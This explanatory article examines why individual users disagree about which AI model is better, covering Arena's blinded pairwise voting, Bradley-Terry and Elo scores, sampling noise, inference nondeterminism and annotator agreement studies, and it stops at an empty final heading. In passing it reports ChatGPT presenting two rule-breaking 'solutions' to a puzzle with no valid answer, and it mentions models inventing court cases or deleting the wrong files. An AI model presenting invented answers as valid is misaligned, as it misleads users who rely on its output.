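# Why Individual Users Disagree About Which AI Model Is Better

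## What it means to say one model is better

Large language models are computer programs that answer questions and write text and code on request. Several companies offer competing models, and people who use the same ones often disagree about which is better. The disagreement matters because developers train new models on such judgments, public leaderboards rank models by them, and companies consult them before releasing or buying a model.

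Ines and Paul, two invented users, try the same two models, A and B, for a week. Ines runs an online shop and mostly wants fixes to its code. Paul teaches history and wants lesson plans. Each gives both models about twenty tasks. Afterwards, Ines says A is better and Paul says B is. One of them may be mistaken, but nothing so far shows it. They could also disagree because a model that fixes code well may plan lessons badly, because they may have used different settings, or because twenty tasks is a small sample.

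### Collecting the judgments

The best-known public source of such judgments is Arena, a website that grew out of a student project at the University of California, Berkeley. *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) announced the site under that name, which later became LMArena and then Arena. A visitor types any prompt, and the site draws two models and shows their answers side by side without naming the models. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes four voting buttons: left is better, right is better, tie, and both are bad. The site reveals the names only after the vote, then draws a new pair.

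In a pairwise comparison, a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one or calls a tie. Arena's founders chose this method because it is hard to set a consistent grading scheme across a large crowd, as *Chatbot Arena*, the research paper on the site, explains (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). One person might give seven out of ten to an answer that another would give nine, but both can say which of two answers they prefer.

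Hiding the model's name from the judge is called blinding, and Arena enforces it fairly strictly. Visitors can also compare two models they pick by name, but Arena's *FAQ* says those votes do not count towards the rankings. Chiang and colleagues also filtered out conversations that mentioned a model or its maker, since a voter can ask the model its name. LMArena explains that voters are unpaid and that the site shows new and top-voted models more often than the rest. Arena (2026) counted 9,241,799 votes on 427 models for its text leaderboard of 22 November 2026.

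People make most judgments of AI models under looser conditions. Chat products commonly put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. Users who click one are judging a single answer, with the product's name in view and no rival answer beside it, and the company hears only from people who bother to click. In a survey, people say which model they prefer overall, so they rely on memory and on whatever they have heard from others. In a published hands-on test, a journalist or blogger gives several models the same few prompts, prints the answers and names a winner. Readers can inspect the prompts and answers, which they can't do with a survey, but the verdict is one person's, and that person usually knew which model wrote which answer. Ines and Paul have each, in effect, run a private hands-on test.

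Besides not being blind, a thumbs rating is an absolute verdict on whether one answer is good enough, while an Arena vote compares two answers. Chen and colleagues express the difference as a rule in which each voter has a threshold, the quality an answer must reach to be acceptable. If both answers fall below the threshold, the voter presses "both are bad"; otherwise the voter picks whichever seems better. A voter with high standards will therefore reject more answers than a lenient one, even if they agree entirely about which of two answers is better. Thumbs-down counts from two groups of users can differ for this reason alone.

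All these methods record what people prefer, which is only one sense of "better". Chiang and colleagues separate tests that rely on human preference from tests with known correct answers, such as exam questions. The two kinds of test can favor different answers. Paul may prefer a fluent lesson plan with a wrong date to a clumsy one with the right date, particularly if he does not check the date.

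### From votes to scores

The simplest summary of many comparisons is the win rate, the share that one model wins against another, with each tie counted as half a win. If model A wins 50 of 100 comparisons, ties 10 and loses 40, its win rate is 55%.

Win rates become awkward once there are many models. The 427 models on Arena's text leaderboard form 90,951 possible pairs, and a model that left the site in 2023 never met one that came out this autumn. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that gives every model a single strength score and predicts the result of any pairing from the difference between two scores. If A has score a and B has score b, then

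P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

If a exceeds b by 0.2, A should win about 55% of comparisons, since 1/(1 + exp(−0.2)) ≈ 0.55. The scores are in logits, the natural logarithm of the odds. Odds of 55 to 45 are about 1.22 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 1.22 is about 0.2. A gap of zero gives 50%, and for small gaps each extra tenth of a logit adds about 2.5 percentage points.

Only differences between scores matter, since adding the same number to every score changes no prediction. Differences also add up along a chain. If A leads B by 0.2 and B leads C by 0.3, then A leads C by 0.5 and should win about 62% of comparisons with it, even if nobody has ever compared the two. A computer finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. The formula assumes that each model has one strength, the same for every voter and every prompt. It therefore can't represent a case in which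 A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A. It also treats the disagreement between Ines and Paul as chance, because it assigns both voters the same odds of preferring each model.

Elo ratings, which come from chess, express the same kind of strength on a larger scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Arena at first updated Elo ratings after each vote. It switched to Bradley-Terry because a fixed model, unlike a chess player, does not improve between games, so the order of votes should not matter.

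Arena still publishes its scores in chess-style points. On the leaderboard of 22 November 2026, the first model had 1,527 points and the fifteenth had 1,493. That gap of 34 points is about 0.2 logits, the case worked above, so the first model would win about 55% of its comparisons with the fifteenth. This calculation treats a 400-point gap as ten-to-one odds, which matches the formula in Arena's launch announcement. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), a critique of single rankings, instead converts 400 points to one logit, which would make the win rate 52%. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), a study that rates models by Arena's method, the default leaderboard has adjusted for the length and formatting of answers since May 2025. The predicted win rate therefore applies to two answers in the same style, and the raw votes may split differently.

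### The same votes as training material

Records of which answers people preferred are called preference data, and developers use them to build models as well as to rank models. A developer can use this data to train a reward model, a second model that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a score. The training often uses the Bradley-Terry formula again, with a and b now standing for the scores of two answers instead of the strengths of two models. It adjusts the reward model until the answers people chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. In the next step, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A model on Arena takes part in thousands of comparisons, but an answer in a preference dataset is typically compared only once, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models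 in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out. The reward model has to infer the other comparisons from similar cases, and if the votes came from people like Ines and Paul, similar cases will have opposite labels. According to Arena's *How It Works*, the company shares some of its visitors' feedback with model developers.

### Five sources of a verdict

Model A can win 55% of votes against model B in very different ways. Every voter might choose A 55% of the time, or 55% of voters might always choose A while the other 45% always choose B. Both cases give the same win rate and Bradley-Terry score, but voters disagree only by chance in the first, whereas in the second they consistently prefer different models. Telling these cases apart requires an account of the five things that go into a user's verdict.

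1. The tasks the user brings. Ines brought code and Paul brought lesson plans. If A is ahead on code and B on lesson plans, both users are right about their own work. The proportions in which someone brings different kinds of work to a model are that person's task mix.
2. The prompts and settings. Ines pays for a subscription, describes each fault in detail and lets the models work at their highest effort setting. Paul types one line into the free versions. They use the same two names for what may be four different products. Arena deals with part of this by ranking some settings separately: Claude Opus 4.6 appears on the November leaderboard both with and without the label "High".
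3. The user's tastes, meaning lasting differences in what people value in an answer. Ines wants the corrected code and nothing else, while Paul likes to see the reasoning laid out.
4. What the user expected. Paul has paid for B in the past and is used to it; Ines had read that A was the one to beat. Chen and colleagues describe a complaint about an AI product as a comparison between what a person receives and what the person expected, and a model's reputation supplies much of the expectation before the first answer arrives.
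5. Chance. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can yield a good answer on Monday and a poor one on Tuesday. Paul's week also happened to contain certain lessons and not others, and he read some of the answers when he was tired. Chance covers whatever would not repeat if the same person ran the same comparison again.

The first four can be pictured as shifts in the gap between the two scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A leads B by 0.2 logits for the average user. Ines's code adds 0.2 in A's favour, so her gap is 0.4 and A wins 60% of her comparisons in the long run. Paul's lesson plans and his taste for worked reasoning each subtract 0.2, so his gap is −0.2 and A wins only 45% of his. Chance affects which model wins each comparison but leaves the gap unchanged. Over twenty tasks, Ines should expect about 12 wins for A and Paul about 9,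 but Ines could easily see fewer than ten and Paul more than ten.

Simply adding the parts together is a simplification, because they probably interact. Paul's preference for long explanations may matter a great deal for a lesson plan and not at all for a translation. The categories can also be hard to separate. Someone who prefers detailed answers may write prompts that ask for them, and it is then unclear whether to attribute the effect to the prompt or the preference.

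Still, each part corresponds to something an experimenter could change. Ines and Paul could swap task lists, run the models under identical settings, have a friend remove the model names from the answers, and repeat the week with new tasks of the same kinds. If they still disagreed, taste would be the most likely remaining explanation. Arena's procedure hides the names and gives both models the same prompt, but voters bring their own tasks and tastes, and a single vote reflects both as well as chance. Arena (2026) lets readers filter its leaderboards by occupation and by expert prompts, which separates out some of the difference in tasks.

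We need to separate the parts because more data affects them differently. More comparisons reduce the part due to chance. The typical error in a win rate shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so four times as many comparisons halve it. If Ines and Paul disagreed only because of chance, a few more months of the same testing would probably lead them to agree.

Differences in taste do not go away with more testing. Each user's results move closer to their long-run rate of preferring A, 60% for Ines and 45% for Paul, and both become surer that they disagree. Pooling equal numbers of their votes gives A about 52%. That is a fair forecast of the next vote from one of the two picked at random, but a poor guide for Paul, who is better off with B. Differences in tasks and settings also persist, but users can do more about them. Paul can raise the effort setting, and Ines can keep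 A for code and use B for her newsletter.

Reputation is a bias, an error that goes in the same direction each time. If people rate an answer higher because it carries a famous name, a million votes cast with the names showing would give a very precise measure of quality and reputation combined. Separating the two requires votes with the names hidden. Paul's loyalty to B is perhaps a preference like any other when the question is what he should pay for. But if his verdict on the answers changes when he cannot see which model wrote them, the verdict depended on more than the answers. Hiding the names may not remove the bias completely, because a voter may recognise a model by its manner. It also doesn't change the standard a voter applies to AI answers in general, which can produce more "both are bad" votes without changing which of the two answers the voter would choose.

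## How much disagreement chance alone produces

Omar and Lena, two more invented users, match in every way that could affect their verdicts. They give models A and B the same kinds of task on the same settings, want the same things from an answer, and can't see which model wrote it. For both of them, A wins 55% of comparisons in the long run. Each tries ten tasks and decides that the model that won more of them is better.

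If p is the long-run win rate, the chance that A wins exactly k of n comparisons is

P(k wins) = n! / (k! (n − k)!) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. With p = 0.55 and n = 10, A leads 50% of the time, B leads 26% of the time, and 23% of users finish level at five each. Omar and Lena contradict each other when A leads for one and B for the other, so

P(opposite winners) = 2 × P(A leads) × P(B leads) = 2 × 0.504 × 0.262 ≈ 0.26

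About a quarter of such pairs would name opposite winners, though they have nothing to disagree about. The same formula gives the figures for other sample sizes, again with a true win rate of 55%:

| Comparisons per user | A leads | Level | B leads | Two users name opposite winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | none | 41% | 48% |
| 10 | 50% | 23% | 26% | 26% |
| 20 | 59% | 16% | 25% | 29% |
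| 100 | 82% | 5% | 13% | 22% |
| 400 | 97% | 1% | 2% | 4% |

A user who compares two models on five prompts picks the worse one 41% of the time. Two such users disagree 48% of the time, just under the 50% expected if the models were equally good. Disagreement rises slightly between ten and twenty comparisons because fewer users end with a tie, then falls slowly.

The calculation treats each comparison as an independent draw from one pool of tasks. If Omar and Lena used the same ten prompts, and each prompt reliably favoured one model, they would agree far more often. Disagreement would also be much rarer if A had a larger lead. At a true win rate of 70%, only 8% of user pairs with ten comparisons each would name opposite winners.

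Ines and Paul have different long-run rates of preferring A, 60% and 45%. After twenty tasks each, they would name opposite winners 48% of the time, compared with 29% for Omar and Lena. A single disagreement between two people is therefore fairly weak evidence that their long-run preferences differ.

### How many comparisons it takes

A user who wants to know whether A is really ahead needs a sample large enough to tell 55% from 50%. Statisticians usually fix two risks in advance. They accept a 5% chance of announcing a difference between equal models, and they ask for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which they call 80% power. The number of comparisons is then roughly

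n ≈ ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

The 1.96 comes from the first risk and the 0.84 from the second. For a 55% win rate (p = 0.55), the formula gives about 780 comparisons. Halving the lead over 50% roughly quadruples the number needed, so a 70% win rate requires 47 comparisons, 60% about 190, and 52% about 4,900.

The first model on Arena's November leaderboard also had a 55% win rate against the fifteenth. At twenty tasks a week, Ines would need about nine months to tell two such models apart, and by then at least one developer would probably have replaced its model. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), a paper on the limits of preference testing, drops ties and calls this the best case, since a tie carries less information about which model is ahead than a decisive vote does. The 780 is therefore best read as decisive votes, and any ties would lengthen Ines's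 wait.

### Why one prompt gives different answers

Some of this chance comes from the models. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the less probable tokens are drawn. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so every run on the same prompt should produce the same text.

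Even at temperature 0, a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes many people's requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. The answer one user gets can therefore depend on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traced most of the variation at temperature 0 to this cause. The company's researchers asked a Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and the responses diverged further after that. When the researchers made the order of addition independent of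 the batch size, all 1,000 responses were the same.

Rounding matters mainly when the choice between tokens was already close. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that it significantly shifted token probabilities that were between 0.2 and 0.8 and had almost no effect on those near 0 or 1. But a long answer has many chances for a token to change, and one changed token alters the context for every later one.

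Ordinary chat products rarely offer a temperature setting, and even programmers can't always use one. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026), a study of removing patients' details from medical notes, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 rejects the setting when used through Amazon's Bedrock service.

### How much the quality varies

For Omar and Lena, the relevant measure is how often a rerun changes something they would care about. Nobody would change their vote over a switch between Queens and New York City.

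Chance alone fairly often changes which item a chatbot recommends first. For *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) sent 200 prompts that call for a list to the public web versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity in July 2026, 50 times each for two countries. Two runs of the same prompt on the same service put a different item first 32% of the time. When two items came first almost equally often, eight runs identified the more frequent one only about half the time, and 25 runs about 60% of the time. So two people who ask the same chatbot for the best board game may well get different answers and form different opinions of the chatbot.

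There were also real differences between the services. Rerunning the same service changed the list, but switching to another changed it more in 94% of the comparisons. When asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini put Kambala first every time, and Perplexity never listed it.

Coding allows a stricter check, since automated tests can show whether a program works. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) had coding agents, which are models plus the programs that let them use tools and keep working, try to fix 500 real software faults ten times each. An agent's total score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst run. Luck affects an individual user more, because the user sees tasks one at a time, while a total over 500 tasks averages out most of the luck. One agent fixed 34% of the faults on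 a typical attempt. Given five attempts, it fixed 53% at least once and only 16% every time, so the outcome depended on the run for about 37% of the faults.

Newer models also vary from run to run. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a test of agents that build web software, 11.5% of 980 tasks switched between pass and fail across two runs of the same model at temperature 0. *EvoWeb* (2026), a similar benchmark, repeated its whole evaluation three times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 each varied by about 0.025 between runs, so the 0.001 gap between their scores is meaningless. Claude Fable 5 varied by only 0.004. The gaps between tiers of model were 0.05 or more, about twice the variation of the noisiest models.

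*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the case of Omar and Lena. The researchers gave agents one fixed job, improving a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each combination of agent and model 52 times. They scored the programs on hidden flights, so human taste didn't affect the results. The same agents did better on average with GLM-5.3 than with the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash, by seven times the standard error, which is far more than luck would explain. Yet a user who ran each model once would have found the smaller one ahead 28% of the time. Differences between agents on the same model were smaller, and even when the researchers averaged three runs of each agent, the weaker one came out ahead 28 to 44% of the time.

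For measured scores like these, the number of runs needed on each side is about

n ≈ 16 × (standard deviation between runs)² / (gap between averages)²

again for 80% power. The change of model needed about 21 runs of each. Telling two agents apart on one model needed between 39 and 113.

Results vary less between reruns for other kinds of work. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) gave several models a full set of project management exam questions five times, and the ranking stayed the same. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) gave models profiles of survey respondents and had them predict each respondent's answers to closed questions, at a low temperature. Over ten runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash were almost perfectly consistent, while GPT-5.4-mini was less consistent. Someone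 who mainly asks short questions with fixed answers would probably see little change on a rerun. But their verdict still depends on which questions came up that week, and the 26% calculated for Omar and Lena applies even if every answer is repeatable, provided they draw different tasks from the pool.

### Published tests and the Surge AI result

Journalists' hands-on tests are often about this small. In September 2026, Amanda Caswell compared two models in Tom's Guide's *I tested ChatGPT-6 vs Claude Opus 5.5 with 5 everyday prompts*. The headline added that "it wasn't even close". According to Tom's Guide's *AI Face-Off* page, one model won four of the five prompts.

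If the two models were equally good, one of them would still win at least four of the five prompts 37.5% of the time (12 of the 32 possible sequences of results). The same page lists four five-prompt comparisons of ChatGPT, against Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Grok and Meta Muse. Even if all four pairs were evenly matched, there would be an 85% chance of at least one 4–1 or 5–0 result.

A 4–1 result is still some evidence of which model is better. If one model has a true win rate of 55% over the other, a 4–1 score is (0.55/0.45)³ ≈ 1.8 times as likely to favor the better model as the worse one. A reader who began with no opinion should end up about 65% confident that the winner is the better model. A day later, in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT-6 or Claude Opus 5.5?*, Caswell gave more measured advice than the headline, writing that choosing between them "isn't as simple as picking a model".

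Some press results pass this check. Tom's Guide's *7-0 wipeout* gave Claude 4.7 all seven tests against ChatGPT-5.5. Two equal models would produce a clean sweep once in 64 tries on average, so luck is a poor explanation for that score. However, one person chose the prompts and judged the answers, so the score may reflect the tasks or the tester's taste as much as the models.

Larger studies can fall short as well when the gap is narrow. Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations to AI developers, ran a blinded comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5 after OpenAI replaced the first with the second in August 2025. Over 850 conversations, Surge AI reported a 48% preference for GPT-4o, 43% for GPT-5 and 9% ties. It called this a slight preference in one place and "a clear preference" in another. Leaving out the ties, a standard check is

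z = (wins − losses) / √(wins + losses) = (408 − 366) / √774 ≈ 1.5

If the two models were equally popular, a gap at least this wide would still appear about 13% of the time (p ≈ 0.13), and researchers conventionally require less than 5%. The published percentages are rounded, but even the most favourable unrounded figures give p ≈ 0.07.

The check also makes the study's result look stronger than it is, because it treats all 850 conversations as independent. Only 490 people took part, so many judged more than once, and someone who likes GPT-4o's manner in one conversation will probably like it in the next. If every evaluator had voted the same way each time, z would be no higher than about 1.2. The data fit anything from a one-point lead for GPT-5 to an eleven-point lead for GPT-4o, so they don't show that people liked the two models equally. Confirming a lead of the size Surge AI observed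 would take about 2,600 decisive votes, and the study had about 770.

### Why small samples convince people

*Belief in the law of small numbers* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1971) argues that people expect a small sample to resemble the whole population far more closely than it does. In one example, which has the same arithmetic as the 4–1 press test, a researcher sees four of the first five infants prefer one toy and feels fairly confident that infants in general prefer it. If infants had no preference, a split at least that uneven, toward either toy, would still have a 3/8 chance of occurring.

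Trained researchers also overestimated how often a small sample would repeat an earlier result. Tversky and Kahneman questioned psychologists at professional meetings, including one for mathematical psychologists. They asked respondents to suppose that an experiment on 20 people had given a significant result, and to estimate the chance that the result for another ten people would also be significant. The median answer was 85%. A reasonable answer was about 48%, and only nine of 84 respondents came near it.

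Tversky and Kahneman also asked psychologists about a student who repeats an experiment and gets a weaker result in the same direction, with the difference between the two results well within chance. Of the four courses of action offered, the most popular was to look for an explanation of the difference, which 30 of 77 psychologists chose. Omar and Lena would probably do the same. They would decide that Lena writes better prompts, or that the company had quietly changed the model on Tuesday, and then they would have no reason to suspect luck. Tversky and Kahneman thought that finding causes for chance differences was why experience does so little to correct the belief.

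Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2017), in *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, found the same bias in experiments that paid people for accurate answers about coin flips. Their participants also underestimated how reliable large samples are. Someone who makes both errors will trust a week of personal use too much and a leaderboard with millions of votes too little, at least as a measure of the average voter's opinion.

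Memory probably adds to this disagreement. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed that people judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, and an absurd failure comes to mind more easily than twenty adequate answers. Suppose both models fail badly on 5% of tasks. Over twenty tasks with each, 46% of users would see at least one bad failure from one model and none from the other. If those users judge by the failures they remember, they will firmly prefer one model even though both are equally reliable.

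People are less likely to post a result that confirms what everyone expected, and writers advertise surprise in their headlines. Tom's Guide's *I tested ChatGPT vs. Grok with 5 questions boomers actually ask*, for example, continues "and the winner surprised me". It is hard to say how strong this selection is for AI models, but it needn't be strong to hide the better model's lead. Suppose 1,000 people each run five prompts on two models, and the better model has a 55% chance of winning each prompt. About 256 people will see the better model win at least four, and about 131 will see the worse one do so. If the second group is twice as likely to post, a reader will find about as many glowing reports for one model as for the other.

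### When one example is enough

When a model makes a disastrous mistake, such as inventing a court case or deleting the wrong files, a user may learn enough from that one example without needing 780 comparisons.

The reply is right in principle. An observation's strength as evidence depends on how much more likely it is under one explanation than the other. Suppose a competent model fails a certain simple task once in 1,000 attempts and a bad one fails it half the time. A single failure is then 500 times as likely from the bad model. By comparison, if the better of two models wins 55% of votes, each vote shifts the odds by a factor of only 0.55/0.45, or about 1.2, so a lead of 31 votes would be needed to match that one failure.

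The first number is hard to know. The seven tests that ChatGPT-5.5 lost included a puzzle about seating five people in a row: A is not at an end, B is exactly two seats from C, D is immediately left of E, and C is not next to A. The prompt asked how many arrangements exist and told the models to list them. Tom's Guide reports that ChatGPT offered two that broke the rules. No valid arrangement exists, as anyone can confirm by trying the four places where D and E fit, so the answer was wrong regardless of the reader's taste. But asking for the solutions of a puzzle that has none can lead a model to invent some, and even very capable models may do this fairly often, though the mistake looks absurd to a person.

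How the example reached the reader also matters. Omar learns a lot if a model fails a simple task he picked in advance, but much less from a screenshot of a failure on social media. A service that gives ten million answers a day and fails once in 1,000 produces 10,000 failures daily, and people share the worst of them. The screenshot shows that the failure can happen, which may be enough to rule out a model for work where it must never happen, but it is almost no evidence of which of two models fails more often.

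Rerunning a prompt helps to show whether a failure is consistent or due to chance. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, the Doubao model scored 0.10 on an expense claim in all three runs, while a Qwen model reached 0.80 only once. Doubao's low score was more informative because it was repeated. If a model fails a prompt five times out of five, its failure rate on that prompt is very probably above 55%. A user can run this test in a few minutes, but without giving the rival model the same five attempts, which takes a few minutes more, the user doesn't know which model, if either, does better on the prompt.

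## How far users really disagree once chance is allowed for

Omar and Lena have the same tastes and tasks, yet over ten comparisons they would name opposite winners about a quarter of the time. A study of real users therefore has to find more disagreement than chance would produce. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, made the most direct attempt to show that users disagree by building a separate leaderboard for each of 115 Arena users.

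The votes came from *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) by LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site. The dataset contains 33,000 conversations with 20 models, collected from April to June 2023, and an anonymous ID links each vote to one of more than 13,000 users. Gârbacea and colleagues kept the 115 users with at least 25 votes, who had typed an average of 59 different prompts each. For each user, they ranked the models that user had voted on, once with Elo ratings and once with the Bradley-Terry model, and compared both rankings with the global ones using Spearman's rank correlation. This is 1 when two rankings have the same order, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

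With Elo, the correlation averaged 0.43 and ranged from −0.32 to 0.90. With Bradley-Terry, it averaged 0.04, which was not significantly different from zero, and 66 of the 115 users had correlations below 0.1. Gârbacea and colleagues concluded that many users have "fundamentally different model preferences" and that a global leaderboard is a poor guide for most people.

They also tried to predict each user's ranking from the topics and writing style of the user's prompts. On 18 users held back from training, the error was 35% lower for Elo and 12% lower for Bradley-Terry than when predicting the average ranking for everyone. This would be good evidence of lasting differences, because differences due to chance can't be predicted, except that the researchers also used those 18 users to choose the design of their prediction models. The improvement would probably be smaller on new users.

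### What identical tastes would produce

Even if all 115 users had the same tastes and brought the same mix of tasks, their rankings would still differ by chance. Each vote compares two of the 20 models, so each model appears only about six times in 59 votes. A win share based on six votes has a standard error of 0.5/√5.9, or about 0.21, so a model with a true win rate of 50% can easily finish on 30% or 70%.

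The real differences between the models have to show through that error. Suppose the models' strengths have a standard deviation of 100 Elo points. A model 100 points above the average beats an average one 64% of the time and wins about 63% against a mixed field, so the true win shares have a standard deviation, s, of about 0.13. With a standard error of e, the expected correlation between one user's win shares and the true ones is

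r = s / √(s² + e²) = 0.13 / √(0.13² + 0.21²) ≈ 0.53

Rank correlations usually come out slightly lower, so users with identical tastes would average about 0.5. The observed Elo figure was 0.43.

This calculation uses win shares instead of Elo ratings, but the choice makes little difference with so few votes. Every model starts at 1,000 points, and each vote moves its rating by about 16 under the setting that Gârbacea and colleagues used. After six appearances, the rating is therefore little more than a count of wins minus losses.

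The assumed spread of 100 points is about right. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) rates 20 models from 826 (LLaMA-13B) to 1,227 (GPT-4), based on votes up to 19 June 2023. The standard deviation of these ratings is about 110, which would raise the expected correlation from 0.53 to 0.57. The other assumptions are rougher. Most of the 115 users probably cast fewer than 59 votes, because a few very active people raise the average, and Arena did not show every model equally often. Both lower the expected correlation. Ties raise it, since a tie adds less random variation than a win or a loss. If a third of the votes were ties, 0.53 would become about 0.61.

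The expected correlation is perhaps 0.45 to 0.6. Dividing the observed 0.43 by each end of that range gives a rough estimate of 0.7 to 0.95 for the correlation between users' long-run rankings and the global one. A correlation of 0.7 would allow for many people like Ines and Paul. But the data are also close to what 115 users identical to Omar would produce, so they don't support the claim that most users' preferences bear little relation to the leaderboard.

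The number of significant results is also weak evidence that users really disagree. Under Elo, 43% of users had a correlation significantly different from zero. With 20 models, a user needs a correlation of about 0.45 to reach significance, so even if everyone had the same tastes and an expected correlation of 0.5, a large minority would fall short. The spread between users is slightly better evidence of real differences. The observed standard deviation was 0.26, while chance alone would produce roughly 0.2 for correlations near 0.43, or somewhat more for users who saw fewer models.

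More votes per person would give a clearer answer. The table uses the same formula, again assuming identical tastes and a spread of 100 Elo points.

| Votes by one user | Appearances per model | Standard error of a win share | Expected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.5 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| 59 | 5.9 | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| 150 | 15 | 0.13 | 0.71 |
| 380 | 38 | 0.08 | 0.85 |

The most active of the 115 users typed 380 prompts. As the number of votes grows, the correlation should keep rising towards 1 if users share the same tastes, but level off below 1 if their tastes differ. The dataset is public, so anyone can check this by plotting the correlations against the number of votes.

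Personal leaderboards would be much noisier for today's best models, because only 34 points separate the top fifteen on Arena's November leaderboard. If each model appeared six times, the ranking from a user with exactly average tastes would have a correlation of about 0.07 with the true ranking.

### Why Elo and Bradley-Terry gave such different answers

Bradley-Terry and Elo used the same votes from the same people, so if users' preferences had no relation to the global ranking, Elo could not have produced an average correlation of 0.43. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Bradley-Terry is more sensitive to individual preferences and that Elo smooths each user's ranking towards the aggregate. But a personal Elo rating starts every model at the same score and uses only that user's votes, so it has no aggregate to smooth towards. In the researchers' prediction exercise, a user's topics and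 writing style also improved Bradley-Terry's predictions less than Elo's, whereas the opposite should have happened if Bradley-Terry captured personal preferences better.

Sparse data are a more likely cause. When a model has won all its comparisons, raising its Bradley-Terry score always makes those votes more probable, so no finite score fits best and the software stops at an arbitrary large number. A model of average strength that appears six times has a 1 in 32 chance of winning or losing every time. With two or three appearances, which is typical for a user with 25 votes, the chance is 1 in 2 or 1 in 4. A model's extreme score then distorts the scores of the models it was compared with. Statisticians usually add a penalty for extreme scores, but the formula that Gârbacea and colleagues give has none. Elo avoids the problem because six votes can't move a rating very far.

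Even so, sparse data probably can't account for a correlation as low as 0.04. A model that wins all its comparisons still lands near the top of the user's ranking, where strong models belong, so the ranking should keep some of the global order. The calculation may contain an error. The printed formula lacks the term that credits the second model when it wins, though that may be only a misprint, because the researchers say they ran Arena's public code. Until someone repeats the calculation with a penalty, the Elo figure is safer to use.

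### Several people judging the same two answers

The 115 users all saw different prompts and answers. A cleaner design shows several people the same pair and counts how often they agree.

Developers have reported agreement rates since the early work on RLHF. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the researchers agreed with each other on 73% of summary comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced ChatGPT's forerunner InstructGPT, reports 73% agreement among the people who labeled the model's training data and 77% among a separate group who did not. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared answers to a fixed set of questions. Pairs of them agreed 81% of the time when both had picked a winner, and 63% when ties counted as a third option.

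Recent studies report a wider range of agreement. In *TaP* (2025), a project on generating preference data, two annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 answer pairs. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of work from 44 occupations, experts spent over an hour on each blinded comparison and agreed 71% of the time. Agreement was lower on personal and social matters. In *AttuneBench* (2026), three people compared answers in emotional conversations and agreed on 58% of pairs on average, compared with about 50% expected by chance. In *SocialArena* (2026), which tests social intelligence, three annotators gave each item one of four labels. They all chose the same label on 39% of items and all chose different labels on 8%, so two annotators agreed about 57% of the time on average, compared with 25% for random guessing.

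Part of this variation comes from how researchers count ties. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), a study of AI-generated research ideas, reports that two human judges gave the same verdict 44% of the time and picked opposite winners 10% of the time. In the other 46% of cases, only one judge saw a tie. The judges therefore disagreed 56% of the time if those cases count as disagreement, but 10% of the time if they don't.

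Agreement also depends on how different the two answers are. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the researchers agreed with each other on about 80% of the easiest comparisons and about 65% of the hardest, which were between two summaries from the same model. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), 25 people judged each of 500 pairs of answers to open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time. On some pairs, the votes were spread almost evenly over all the options.

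Some disagreements go beyond close calls. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 12,000 answer pairs from the HelpSteer2 dataset, each rated by three to five people. In 24% of the pairs, annotators favored opposite answers and at least one had more than a slight preference. But the researchers who compared summaries agreed on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed with each other. If their earlier disagreements had been about taste, discussion should have helped less. Probably one of them had often missed an error that the other pointed out, although some may have just given way.

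A low agreement rate doesn't show that people want different things. If every voter picks A 55% of the time, two voters agree with probability 0.55² + 0.45², or 50.5%. The figure is the same if 55% of voters always pick A and the rest always pick B. Adding more people doesn't distinguish the two cases, because either can produce a 14–11 split among 25 voters. Researchers have to ask the same person again. Voters in the first case would repeat their own choice 50.5% of the time, and voters in the second would repeat it every time.

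### One person judging the same pair twice

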